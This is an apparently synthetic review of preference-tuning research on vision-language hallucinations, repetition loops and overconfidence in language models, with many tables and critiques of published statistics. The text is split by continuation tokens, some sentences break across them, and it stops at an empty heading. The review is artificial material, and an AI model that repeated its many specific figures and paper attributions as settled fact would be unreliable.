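An altered video may still fit the original answer, which Ding and colleagues call a false rejection. For example, playing a clip backwards changes the correct answer to a question about the order of events, but not to one about where an object is. In their experiments, replacing a clip with another from the same long video improved hallucination scores by 3.5% but lowered general scores by 1.1%. Their method creates several altered clips for each question and gives the most weight to those that change the model's output most. It improved results on a test of video hallucination by 5.3% and kept general performance stable.

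### Corrected descriptions that the model would not write

A stronger model can correct a description, but the corrected text is off-policy, and the model in training may be very unlikely to write it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that models can't learn such answers through DPO. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a corrected description from −200 to −150 and leaves the rejected one unchanged. This widens the margin between them by 50 and, at β = 0.1, cuts the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to less than 0.01. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, although the model is still extremely unlikely to write the correction.

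Across 200 heavily corrected descriptions, ordinary DPO hardly changed the average log-probability per token. The paper goes further than this result supports when it says that such answers can never be learned. That would be true only if the reference model gave them a probability of exactly zero, which real models do not do.

The paper's method, OPA-DPO (for on-policy alignment), therefore makes the corrections more likely before DPO begins. It has four steps:

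1. The model describes a set of images.
2. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, finds the errors, rates how serious they are and rewrites the faulty sentences with as few changes as possible.
3. The model goes through a short stage of SFT on the corrected descriptions and on good descriptions from an existing dataset. The result becomes the reference model.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer both kinds of good description to its original ones. In the comparison with the corrected descriptions, serious errors get more weight.

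The final loss also includes pairs that change the image by masking 30% of its pixels, and a term that discourages the model from making good descriptions less likely than they were under the reference model. The researchers trained on 4,800 samples and used AMBER to compare versions with and without the SFT stage.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | 7B: hallucination rate | 7B: coverage | 13B: hallucination rate | 13B: coverage |
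|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| SFT stage only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO stage only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

SFT seems to help DPO learn from the corrections, in addition to reducing errors on its own. If each stage removed the same proportion of errors in combination as it does alone, the error rates would be about 15% for the smaller model and 18% for the larger one. The actual rates with both stages are lower.

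This result differs from that of the experiments on biographies, where chosen answers from a better-informed source made models less truthful, probably because those biographies contained facts that were neither in the prompt nor in the model's memory. A corrected description contains only what the model could in principle get from the image. The corrections also change as little as possible, so the chosen and rejected answers have much the same style.

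Part of the improvement comes from caution. The smaller model's coverage fell by almost four points. On POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about objects, the share of its "yes" answers that were correct rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but it gave fewer of them, and overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. The image pairs also mattered. Without them, the smaller model's hallucination rate was 15.4%, and 15.7% of its descriptions ended in repetition, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

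Preference tuning can also get good results without corrections. RLAIF-V, an earlier method that samples both answers in each preference pair from the model, reached a hallucination rate of 16.2% on AMBER with 16,000 samples. On MMHal-Bench, a set of questions about images, 38% of its answers contained hallucinations, compared with 45% for OPA-DPO.

### Choosing more useful errors

Rejected answers are less useful when their errors are too easy to spot. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied a public dataset of 180,000 pairs. Its rejected answers came from models given weakened image information, or from a language model used to insert errors. During DPO, the margin grew much faster on easy pairs than on hard ones.

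DA-DPO reduces the influence of easy pairs earlier in training. It uses two existing models to estimate how easy a pair is. CLIP scores how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA supplies the probability of each answer. Easier pairs get a higher β, within a range of 0.2 to 0.4, so their weight shrinks faster as the margin grows. The table gives results on AMBER and on GQA, a test of reasoning about images.

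| LLaVA-1.5 | 7B: hallucination rate | 7B: coverage | 7B: GQA | 13B: hallucination rate | 13B: coverage | 13B: GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 36.4% | 51.0% | 62.0% | 33.9% | 52.4% | 63.0% |
| DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% | 45.3% | 45.7% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| DA-DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 59.8% | 32.2% | 59.0% | 61.5% |

Ordinary DPO barely lowered the hallucination rate of the smaller model and raised that of the larger one. Coverage rose in both, meaning they mentioned more of the real objects, and fuller descriptions have more room for mistakes. DA-DPO kept most of the extra coverage with fewer hallucinations. Its advantage on GQA is harder to judge. The score of 45.3% comes from a model that the dataset's creators released, so differences in training may explain part of the drop. In the larger model, DA-DPO led ordinary DPO by only 0.6 points.

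Yang, Guo and colleagues instead look for the model's own habitual errors in their method, HII-DPO. They masked objects in photographs and kept an image only if the model mentioned the masked object in at least five of ten descriptions. They then built preference pairs from the model's own sentences about these images. The two answers in a pair begin with the same text and differ in one sentence, which mentions an absent object in the rejected answer and only visible objects in the chosen one. An object detector checks the sentences, so the method needs no human labels or commercial model.

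After preference tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 35.5% to 13.5%. On Object HalBench, another test of image descriptions, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.7% to 4.0%. General ability changed little: accuracy fell slightly on VQAv2 (78.5% to 77.8%) and rose on science questions (66.8% to 68.6%). The main results don't include coverage, so the model may also have become less thorough.

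SENTINEL, which also trains on single sentences but without masked images, had reached 14.6% on AMBER and 5.5% on Object HalBench, so most of the improvement on ordinary photographs probably comes from comparing single sentences. The masked images helped more on the test built from such images, where the model mentioned the hidden object in 18.8% of descriptions after HII-DPO and 38.8% after SENTINEL.

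The improvement was smaller when the researchers asked about the hidden object directly. After HII-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-13B mentioned the hidden object in 17.5% of descriptions, but when asked, it still said the object was visible 43.8% of the time. The training pairs were descriptions, and the model seems to have become better at leaving the object out than at recognising that it is missing.

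## Does preference tuning stop repetition and endless loops?

Preference tuning usually makes loops much rarer but seldom eliminates them. Each study below that counted loops before and after training found fewer afterwards. However, many of the tests of DPO on whole answers were small, and some had fewer than ten loops. The evidence is stronger for a newer method that corrects only the token where a loop begins, which worked in six models ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters.

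### Penalties on repeated tokens

The simplest remedies change how the software picks tokens and leave the model unchanged. A presence penalty or repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the text. This discourages copying, but it also penalises repetition that the text needs, as in tables, contracts and computer programs.

A repetition penalty can also make looping worse. In one test from *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a 26-billion-parameter model answered the same prompt eight times. The penalty raised the number of tight loops from two to seven, although more of the answers eventually ended on their own. A single prompt cannot show how often this happens.

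Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds the penalty into the model. At each position t it adds a second term to the ordinary SFT loss:

L_t = − log π(y_t | context) − α Σ log [1 − π(c | context)]

The sum runs over the tokens c that have already appeared, except the correct next token. The term grows as the model gives those tokens more probability, and α sets its strength.

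Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, object that unlikelihood training lowers the probability of repeated tokens without showing the model what to write instead. They tested it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had pruned, removing a quarter of its width to compress it, and then retrained. When this model continued 1,000 Wikipedia passages, a repeated phrase took up more than 30% of the text in 7.3% of cases. Unlikelihood training reduced this rate to 5.4%, but on a set of instructions it raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%.

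A preference pair shows the model what to write instead of a loop. The rejected answer contains a complete loop, and the chosen answer is a good response to the same prompt, including the point where it ends. Words that a good answer has to repeat also appear in the chosen answer, so DPO shouldn't generally suppress them. However, DPO penalizes the whole rejected answer, including any correct text before the loop. This does little harm if the chosen answer contains much the same text.

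### Transcribing Brazilian Portuguese pages

Cardoso and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this idea. Their transcription models sort each page into header, margin, footer and main text. Pages with tables or rows of dots can trigger loops. In one example, the model was transcribing a table of drug tests when it began alternating the digits 1 and 2 endlessly.

A loop also slows other users' requests, because it occupies memory until it reaches the length limit. Cardoso and colleagues measured this on three document collections, with up to 30 requests running at once. While a loop was running, the other requests took 15% to 71% longer on average. The researchers estimated that replacing the loops with requests of normal length would have cut total processing time by 4%, 10% and 42% in the three collections.

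They first ran SFT on a collection of mostly Brazilian Portuguese pages. For DPO, they took 23,726 of the pages and had four of the fine-tuned models transcribe each one. The reference transcription, which larger models had written, served as a fifth candidate. The judge, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, scored every candidate out of 1000.

Five candidates give ten possible pairs per page, or 237,260 in total. The researchers discarded a pair if both answers scored below 800, since neither was a good example. The better answer had to lead by at least 400 points if it scored between 800 and 899, or by at least 200 if it scored 900 or more. These rules left 49,170 pairs, and some of the rejected answers in these pairs were loops.

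They tested five model families on a separate benchmark of 496 pages. The table gives the number of pages that ended in a loop, calculated from the published percentages. The quality score averages two measures of how closely the output matches the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Loops before SFT | Loops after SFT | Loops after DPO | Quality before SFT | Quality after SFT | Quality after DPO |
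|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 7 (1.41%) | 5 (1.01%) | 2 (0.40%) | 0.823 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 13 (2.62%) | 8 (1.61%) | 1 (0.20%) | 0.791 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12 (2.42%) | 8 (1.61%) | 5 (1.01%) | 0.839 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3 (0.60%) | 16 (3.23%) | 7 (1.41%) | 0.549 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4B | about 168 (33.96%) | 80 (16.13%) | 20 (4.03%) | 0.214 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

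### How much could be chance?

Loops fell after DPO in all five families, but most of the counts are very small. The headline 87.6% reduction, for Nanonets-OCR2-3B, is a drop from eight looping pages to one. If DPO had no effect, a drop at least that large would still appear in about 4% of such tests. The corresponding figure is 9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 45% for olmOCR-2-7B and 58% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Only Gemma's improvement is clearly too large to be due to chance.

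These calculations treat the runs before and after DPO as independent samples. Both runs used the same pages, so a page-by-page comparison would be more sensitive, but the published totals are not enough to make one.

The combined evidence is stronger. Without Gemma, total loops in the other four families fell from 37 to 15, a drop that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time under the same assumption. DPO therefore probably reduces loops on this task, but these results don't show how large the reduction is for a particular model.

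Cardoso and colleagues report an average reduction of 59.4%, based on a table that lists olmOCR-2-7B at 0.60% after DPO. Their main results table gives 0.40%, which would make the average reduction about 63%. The two values differ by only one page, but this changes olmOCR-2-7B's reduction from 41% to 60%.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the rejected loops. The study did not test DPO without them, and they probably appeared in a minority of the pairs. If the four models looped on 1% to 2% of pages, their 94,904 transcriptions contained roughly 950 to 1,900 loops. Each loop could appear in at most four pairs, so loops would appear in no more than about 15% of the pairs. The remaining pairs, which favoured complete and correctly structured transcriptions, may also have helped.

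### When fine-tuning or compression adds loops

Qwen2.5-VL-3B is the only model in the table that looped more often after SFT. The number of pages with loops rose from 3 to 16, which is unlikely to be chance, and DPO reduced it only to 7. DPO also lowered the model's quality score from 0.819 to 0.793, while the other four models' scores barely changed or rose slightly. The original model looped less, but it transcribed the pages badly, with a quality score of 0.549.

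The type of SFT can matter too. Full SFT reduced the share of pages on which Gemma looped from 34% to 16%. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed, the share rose to 52%.

Compression can bring loops back after DPO. Quantisation stores a model's numbers at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. In the main results, the two models that Cardoso and colleagues released have the same degeneration rates after quantisation as before, 0.40% and 0.20%. Their appendix gives less reassuring figures:

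| Precision after DPO | olmOCR-2-7B | Nanonets-OCR2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| 8-bit floating point | 1.21% | 0.20% |
| 8-bit integer | 0.60% | 1.81% |
| 4-bit weights | 1.61% | 11.09% |

In the appendix, none of the quantised versions of the larger model has the 0.40% loop rate reported in the main results, but the differences amount to a few pages and could be chance. The smaller model looped on 8 pages before DPO and 1 page after it, but its 4-bit version looped on 55. Only the 8-bit floating-point version of the smaller model clearly supports the claim that quantisation left the rate unchanged.

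Pruning also increased repetition in Lee and colleagues' tests. Under greedy decoding, the share of repetitive texts rose from 27% for the original model to 63% after pruning and retraining. A developer who compresses a model after preference tuning therefore needs to measure its rate of looping again.

### Banking software and chat models

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, dealt with loops in a system that documents the code of banking software. A job that normally took 28 minutes could take up to 160 when the model looped. The model repeated similar business rules, listed the same method call over and over, or wrote endless closing statements in the code for a diagram.

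The researchers made rejected answers by repeating a line of the output 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The chosen answers were correct and contained no loops.

| Task | Test cases | Repetition before | Repetition after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 30 | 13–30% | 0% |
| Method calls | 25 | 60% | 2% |
| Diagram code | 28 | 45% | 0% |

The 2% can't come from a single pass through 25 cases, because one failure would be 4%. No whole number of cases out of 28 gives 45% either. Wang and colleagues may have averaged several runs, but they do not say so. Zero failures in 30 cases is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Still, the improvement is hard to doubt, since 60% of 25 cases is 15 failures.

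Their DPO results cover repetition and processing time but not output quality. In their example pair about business rules, the chosen answer is also much shorter and less detailed than the rejected one. Training on such pairs could teach the model to leave out rules as well as to avoid loops.

Decoding changes worked about as well for this company. With greedy decoding, 17 of 22 runs had repetition problems. Beam search with five partial texts had none in 20 runs when the software was set to stop after five finished candidates. Without that setting, 6 of 10 runs failed. Beam search needed five times as much memory for the text in progress, but no training. It is less suitable for open-ended writing, where Lee and colleagues note that it often produces repetition. A presence penalty removed the repeated business rules but did not solve the other two problems.

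DPO had reduced repetition in chat models before either of these studies. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, followed a method from the report on DeepSeek LLM, a Chinese open model. They searched their archive for answers with repetition and generated clean answers to the same requests, which gave them about 40,000 pairs.

They then kept only the pairs in which both answers had low perplexity under the model they planned to train. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The cut-off was the level below which 95% of the model's own answers fell, so the remaining pairs resembled on-policy data even if other models had written them. This left about 7,000 pairs for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6,000 for one with 29 billion.

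| Answers with | 7 billion: before | 7 billion: after | 29 billion: before | 29 billion: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loops | 2.19% | 0.42% | 9.41% | 2.42% |
| Limited repetition | 11.7% | 3.55% | 20.43% | 8.71% |

The reductions range from 57% to 81%. The test requests tended to provoke repetition, so repetition rates in ordinary use would be lower. Kutalev and Markoff do not give the number of requests, so it is impossible to judge how much of the difference is due to chance.

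### Correcting the start of a loop

DPO on whole answers trains on thousands of tokens, but a loop may depend on only a few. Lee and colleagues found where each repetitive text began to repeat, changed two tokens there by choosing from the model's two most likely options, and let the model continue. Under greedy decoding, the share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. With sampling, it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but part of that drop may be luck, since a second sampled attempt might have avoided the loop without the changes.

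Their analysis separates the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it:

P(long loop) ≤ R × ρⁿ

R is the probability of entering a loop, ρ is the highest probability of staying in it at any step, and n is the number of steps the loop must last to dominate the text. If n is 300, ρⁿ is about 5% when ρ is 0.99 and about 0.2% when ρ is 0.98. A small increase in the chance of escaping at each step can therefore prevent most long loops, even if the model enters loops as often as before.

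The RePAIR method trains on pairs of continuations that begin where the repetition starts. The rejected continuation is the pruned model's loop, and the chosen one comes from the model before pruning. On Llama-3.1-8B, 9.7% of four-token sequences were repeats after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.5% after DPO and 5.5% after RePAIR. The advantage of targeting the start looks modest in this test, since DPO achieved about three quarters of RePAIR's reduction. RePAIR also made the model slightly worse at predicting real text.

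*Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, is the largest study and goes further by training on a single token. After SFT, the models went through final token preference optimisation (FTPO). The method comes from Antislop, a 2025 project to suppress overused phrases, and the company Liquid AI had already adapted it to target loops in small reasoning models.

Each Jais model generated long answers at low temperatures, where loops are most common. A program searched these answers for any passage that repeated at least four times in a row. The first token of the first repetition became the rejected token, and up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's predictions at that position became the chosen tokens. This produced about 11,000 on-policy training examples per model.

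If z_c is the logit of a chosen token and z_r that of the rejected one, the main part of the loss is the average over the chosen tokens of

w × log(1 + exp(2 − Δ)), where Δ = z_c − z_r

The weight w is 1 when the two logits are equal and falls steadily as the gap between them, Δ, grows. It reaches zero at Δ = 2, where the chosen token is about seven times as likely as the rejected one. DPO, by contrast, always rewards a wider gap. A second part of the loss penalises changes to the logits of all other tokens. Training also stops early, once about 35% of the chosen tokens are more likely than the rejected one.

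| Jais 3 model (parameters) | Loops after SFT | Loops after FTPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| 375 billion (mixture of experts) | 5.4% | 1.9% |

FTPO cut the largest model's loops from about 500 to about 170. Each loop rate comes from 9,183 answers, so chance cannot explain the drops. On the 7-billion-parameter model, FTPO also raised the average score on Arabic benchmarks by about two points, because an answer stuck in a loop never reaches its conclusion.

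The measured rates have two limitations. The same program found the loops used for training and counted those that remained, so the count would miss any new kind of repetition the program can't detect. The test also used temperatures of 0.1 to 0.6, below the 0.7 or 1.0 that the developers recommend. Loops are probably rarer in ordinary use than the SFT figures suggest, so FTPO would have fewer to remove.

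*Jais 3* doesn't compare single-token training with whole-answer DPO, so its larger reductions don't prove that single-token training is better. Its models, prompts and definition of a loop also differ from those in the other studies.

The same approach can also apply to an AI agent's actions. An agent may repeat an action, such as running a command that has already failed. *DeLoop* (2026) describes using DPO on pairs of actions that share the same history, where the rejected action continues a loop. Its 8-billion-parameter model trained on 8,000 such pairs from its own runs.

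### Why DPO can both cause and cure repetition

These results seem to conflict with Ren and Sutherland's suggestion that DPO can make models more prone to loops. In the image-description experiments by Yang, Luo and colleagues, some outputs also ended in repetition after one version of the training.

The effect of preference tuning on repetition probably depends on what the rejected answer contains. The squeezing effect comes from lowering the probability of unlikely outputs. But a loop is a likely output, at least once it has begun, so lowering its probability shifts probability to the alternatives.

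Suppose a model has just finished a sentence and gives a probability of 0.60 to the token that would start copying that sentence, 0.30 to one that would move on, and 0.10 to a stray token. One gradient step of size 1 against the copying token lowers its probability to 0.44 and raises the probability of the token that moves on to slightly more than that, so greedy decoding now picks the token that moves on. The same step against the stray token instead raises the copying token's probability to 0.71. Training against a rejected answer therefore makes a loop less likely if the answer contains that loop, but can strengthen the loop if the answer has some other, unlikely fault.

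The same reasoning suggests that whole-answer DPO acts mainly near the start of a loop. The downward push on a rejected token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.4 for a copying token when p is 0.6, but only 0.001 once repetition has raised p to 0.999. The total push on hundreds of nearly certain tokens might therefore be no larger than the push on the first uncertain one. That would help explain why DPO came fairly close to RePAIR in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

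Training at the start of the loop also helps because the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, so squeezing largely cancels out.

*Rethinking DPO* criticises DPO because rejected answers dominate its loss, which weakens the push towards the chosen ones. That imbalance may be useful for removing loops.

This account is an inference from the theory, and none of the loop studies tested it directly. The pairs used by Cardoso and colleagues also complicate it. They came from four models and a reference transcription, so many of the rejected answers were off-policy for each trained model, which would normally risk squeezing. Loops may be less affected than other errors, because once a text contains several copies of a line, most language models give the next copy a high probability, whichever model wrote the text. The first step into the loop could still be unlikely for the model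 in training.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma-3-4B had the lowest quality scores after SFT. Cardoso and colleagues chose four models to supply the answers because they performed well, so these two were probably not among them. Both looped less after DPO, as the account predicts for off-policy loops, but quality fell in one and rose in the other. A direct test would be to record how likely each rejected loop was before DPO and check whether training on likely loops removes more repetition than training on unlikely ones.

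## Why can preference tuning make a model more confidently wrong?

Preference tuning can reduce the number of false answers and still make the remaining ones more confident. Part of the cause is that judges tend to favour assured answers, so the training data can mark a confident falsehood as the preferred answer. The training objective can also push probability towards the model's best guess, even when every label is correct. In Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, confident errors rose from 63 to 258 after SFT and to 621 after DPO. Training a model to say "I don't know" can prevent some of these errors, but the model usually gives fewer correct answers too. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

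### How often a model is wrong, and how sure it is

The experiments on factual accuracy mostly measured how often a model was wrong. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, which compared several methods on LLaMA-7B. A larger model judged whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. DPO and KTO did best on instructions unlike the training data, and SFT alone did worst. These scores don't depend on the probability the tested model gave its answers, so they don't measure how confident it was when it was wrong.

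A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Before preference tuning, it gives 50 answers a probability of 0.9 and gets 45 of them right. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.5 and gets 25 right. The model is perfectly calibrated and gets 70 answers right in all. After tuning, it gives all 100 answers a probability of 0.95 and gets 75 right. The model makes fewer errors, but a company that accepts every answer above 0.85 and sends the rest to a person is worse off. It used to accept 50 answers with 5 errors, and now it accepts 100 with 25.

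The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. In the example, ECE rises from 0 to 0.20.

Real models show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, tuning raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8% but roughly tripled average ECE, from 0.062 to 0.193. Adding the chat template, the fixed text that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, raised ECE further to 0.220.

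The models were also more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. When asked whether an answer was correct, they assigned "true" an average probability 16 points higher if the answer was in the assistant's turn than if the same answer was in the user's. Moving an answer to the user's turn before asking is therefore an easy way to get a more realistic estimate.

Instruction tuning usually combines SFT with preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't show which stage does the damage.

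### Judges prefer assured answers

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) tested whether reward models favour confidence for its own sake. The researchers took answers from a public test set and attached a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high confidence score, whether the answer was originally the better or the worse of its pair. Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a model trained with DPO, had the same bias when the researchers used its probabilities as a reward. When asked for its confidence, it also rated its own answers near the top of the scale, while its SFT version used more of the range.

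Language models used as judges also penalise answers that express uncertainty. In one test from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters preferred a stronger GPT model's answers to a weaker one's in 58.6% of comparisons. When the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to the stronger model's answers without changing their content, the figure fell to 22.8%.

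*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which annotators often preferred fluent, confident answers to hedged ones. It warns that rewarding length and confidence encourages detailed fabrications. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that training on human feedback can also lead models to adjust their confidence to suit the user's beliefs.

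These preferences can put a false answer on the chosen side of a pair, as with the judge who preferred Sydney to Canberra as the capital of Australia. F-DPO's label flipping would correct that pair. If both answers were false, flipping would not help, and the more confident one could still be preferred.

In *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) tried to isolate the effect of tone by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on pairs whose chosen answers had an authoritative style. Its accuracy score fell from 0.78 after SFT to 0.30, and its calibration score fell from 0.64 to 0.32. But DPO on the original pairs, without the added style, lowered the calibration score further, to 0.16. The scores only rank six models against each other, and the training settings differed. The authoritative answers also came from a different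 model than the rejected ones, a mismatch that did harm in the experiments on factual accuracy. The results are therefore weak evidence about tone, but they fit the view that ordinary preference data can damage calibration.

Leng and colleagues propose correcting the reward model with extra pairs. They attach both a high and a low confidence score to each answer and train with the loss

L = − log σ(R(y⁺, high) − R(y⁺, low)) − log σ(R(y⁻, low) − R(y⁻, high))

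where R is the reward. High confidence now earns more on a good answer and less on a bad one. On a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model gave Llama3-8B an ECE 6.4 points lower than the standard method, and accuracy 2.7 points higher. A version for DPO also lowered ECE without reducing accuracy.

### Confident errors at each stage of training

*The Alignment Paradox*, from September 2026, is the most detailed study of how training changes confident errors. Its researchers put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Of these questions, 12,509 came from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The models used greedy decoding. An answer's confidence was the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

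p̄ = exp[(1/T) Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})]

A confident error is a wrong answer with p̄ of at least 0.95. This threshold is somewhat easier to reach than it looks. If a name has four tokens and the last three have probabilities close to 1 once the first is given, the first needs a probability of only about 0.81 (0.95⁴).

The table shows how many confident errors each model made, and what share of all its confident answers they represent.

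| Model | Errors: base | Errors: tuned | Share wrong: base | Share wrong: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Preference tuning increased the number of confident errors by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of the increase arises because tuned models give more confident answers overall, but the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, by a factor of three to ten. Grading mistakes explain very little of the increase, since two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493.

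The paper's tables are inconsistent, so figures are only comparable within one table. In the comparison above, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 41.6% after tuning, but in a breakdown by question set, it rose from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The base model made 97 confident errors in one table and 63 in the other. It is therefore unclear from the paper whether tuning made these models more or less accurate, but both tables show a large rise in confident errors.

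To check how much of the rise came from the chat template, the researchers also gave the tuned models the questions in a plain question-and-answer format and counted confident errors again.

| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The paper attributes most of the rise to changes in the models' parameters, but this table supports a weaker conclusion. Without the template, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the parameters clearly matter. But removing the template also eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B. The comparison is also imperfect, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples that the plain format lacked. In the multiple-choice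 test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the template accounted for only about a sixth of the rise in ECE.

The best evidence on preference tuning itself comes from Tülu 3, because its developers published a version of the model from each training stage. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tülu 3 8B | Confident errors | Confident correct answers | Share wrong |
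|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | about 1,450 | 4.2% |
| After SFT | 258 | about 2,950 | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 621 | about 4,740 | 11.6% |
| After RLVR | 852 | about 5,480 | 13.5% |

SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors, and DPO then added 363 more, the largest increase at any stage. DPO also added about 1,800 confident correct answers, so roughly one in six of the extra confident answers was wrong. Answer length can't explain the trend, since the average answer had about three tokens at every stage. In Zephyr, the other model family the researchers followed, confident errors rose from 13 after SFT to 655 after DPO. But those two figures are hard to compare because Zephyr's answers also grew from about 10 tokens to more than 30.

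Sampling more answers doesn't reliably expose these errors. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral-7B repeated the same wrong answer about 68% of the time. The researchers also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It ranked a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one 78% of the time on base models but 51% of the time on tuned models, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This could be a problem for methods that use a model's consistency to label new preference pairs, such as the confidence version of Tian and colleagues' recipe.

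### Does the loss ever stop pushing?

*The Alignment Paradox* attributes overconfidence to the DPO loss. A larger margin always lowers that loss, so the paper concludes that training drives both the margin and the model's confidence towards infinity.

The premise is right for a single pair, but the conclusion doesn't describe real training. A pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its margin m grows, and is roughly proportional to e^(−βm) once m is large. If each step moves the margin in proportion to that weight, the margin grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. At β = 0.1, each further increase of 23 in the margin then takes about ten times as many steps as the one before.

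The argument also assumes that the margin and the model's confidence on a new question rise together. The margin compares two answers in a training pair, while confidence on a new question depends on how far the most likely token's logit lies above the next-highest logit, which I will call the token's lead.

 The proof doesn't establish that a larger margin on the training pairs produces a larger lead on questions outside them.

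The experimental results are mixed. In Mistral-7B, the lead grew throughout ten epochs of DPO, from 3.61 to 4.51, but confident errors peaked at epoch 8 and then fell. Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth. The paper's explanation is that Qwen3-8B was unusually uncertain to begin with, but the theory predicts the most growth where the reference model is uncertain.

DPO can make a model overconfident even with a finite margin. Suppose that on some type of question, a model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that each is right exactly that often. A perfect judge compares two candidates at a time, marks the correct one as chosen, and skips the pair if both are wrong. The leading candidate then wins 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, of its comparisons with each rival. If the model can't tell these questions apart, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.57, which at β = 0.1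 means a margin m of 2.9. This margin multiplies the candidate's odds against each rival by about 18 and raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.92, even though it is still right only 40% of the time.

At β = 1, the probability would rise only to 0.47. Measurements on Mistral-7B also showed fewer confident errors at higher β. After one epoch of DPO, the model made 1,701 at β = 0.05, 1,630 at β = 0.1 and 1,595 at β = 0.2.

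SFT on the correct answers would ideally leave the three probabilities at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, because its loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar difference in Qwen3-4B, which was well calibrated after SFT but less so when trained on the same data with DPO instead. DPO's chosen answers were the SFT examples themselves, so a judge's preference for confident prose can't explain the gap. But for trivia and mathematics the rejected answer was empty text, which rewards the model for answering at all. In practice, SFT also falls short of the ideal, as the fourfold rise in Tülu 3 shows.

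### A cap on the margin

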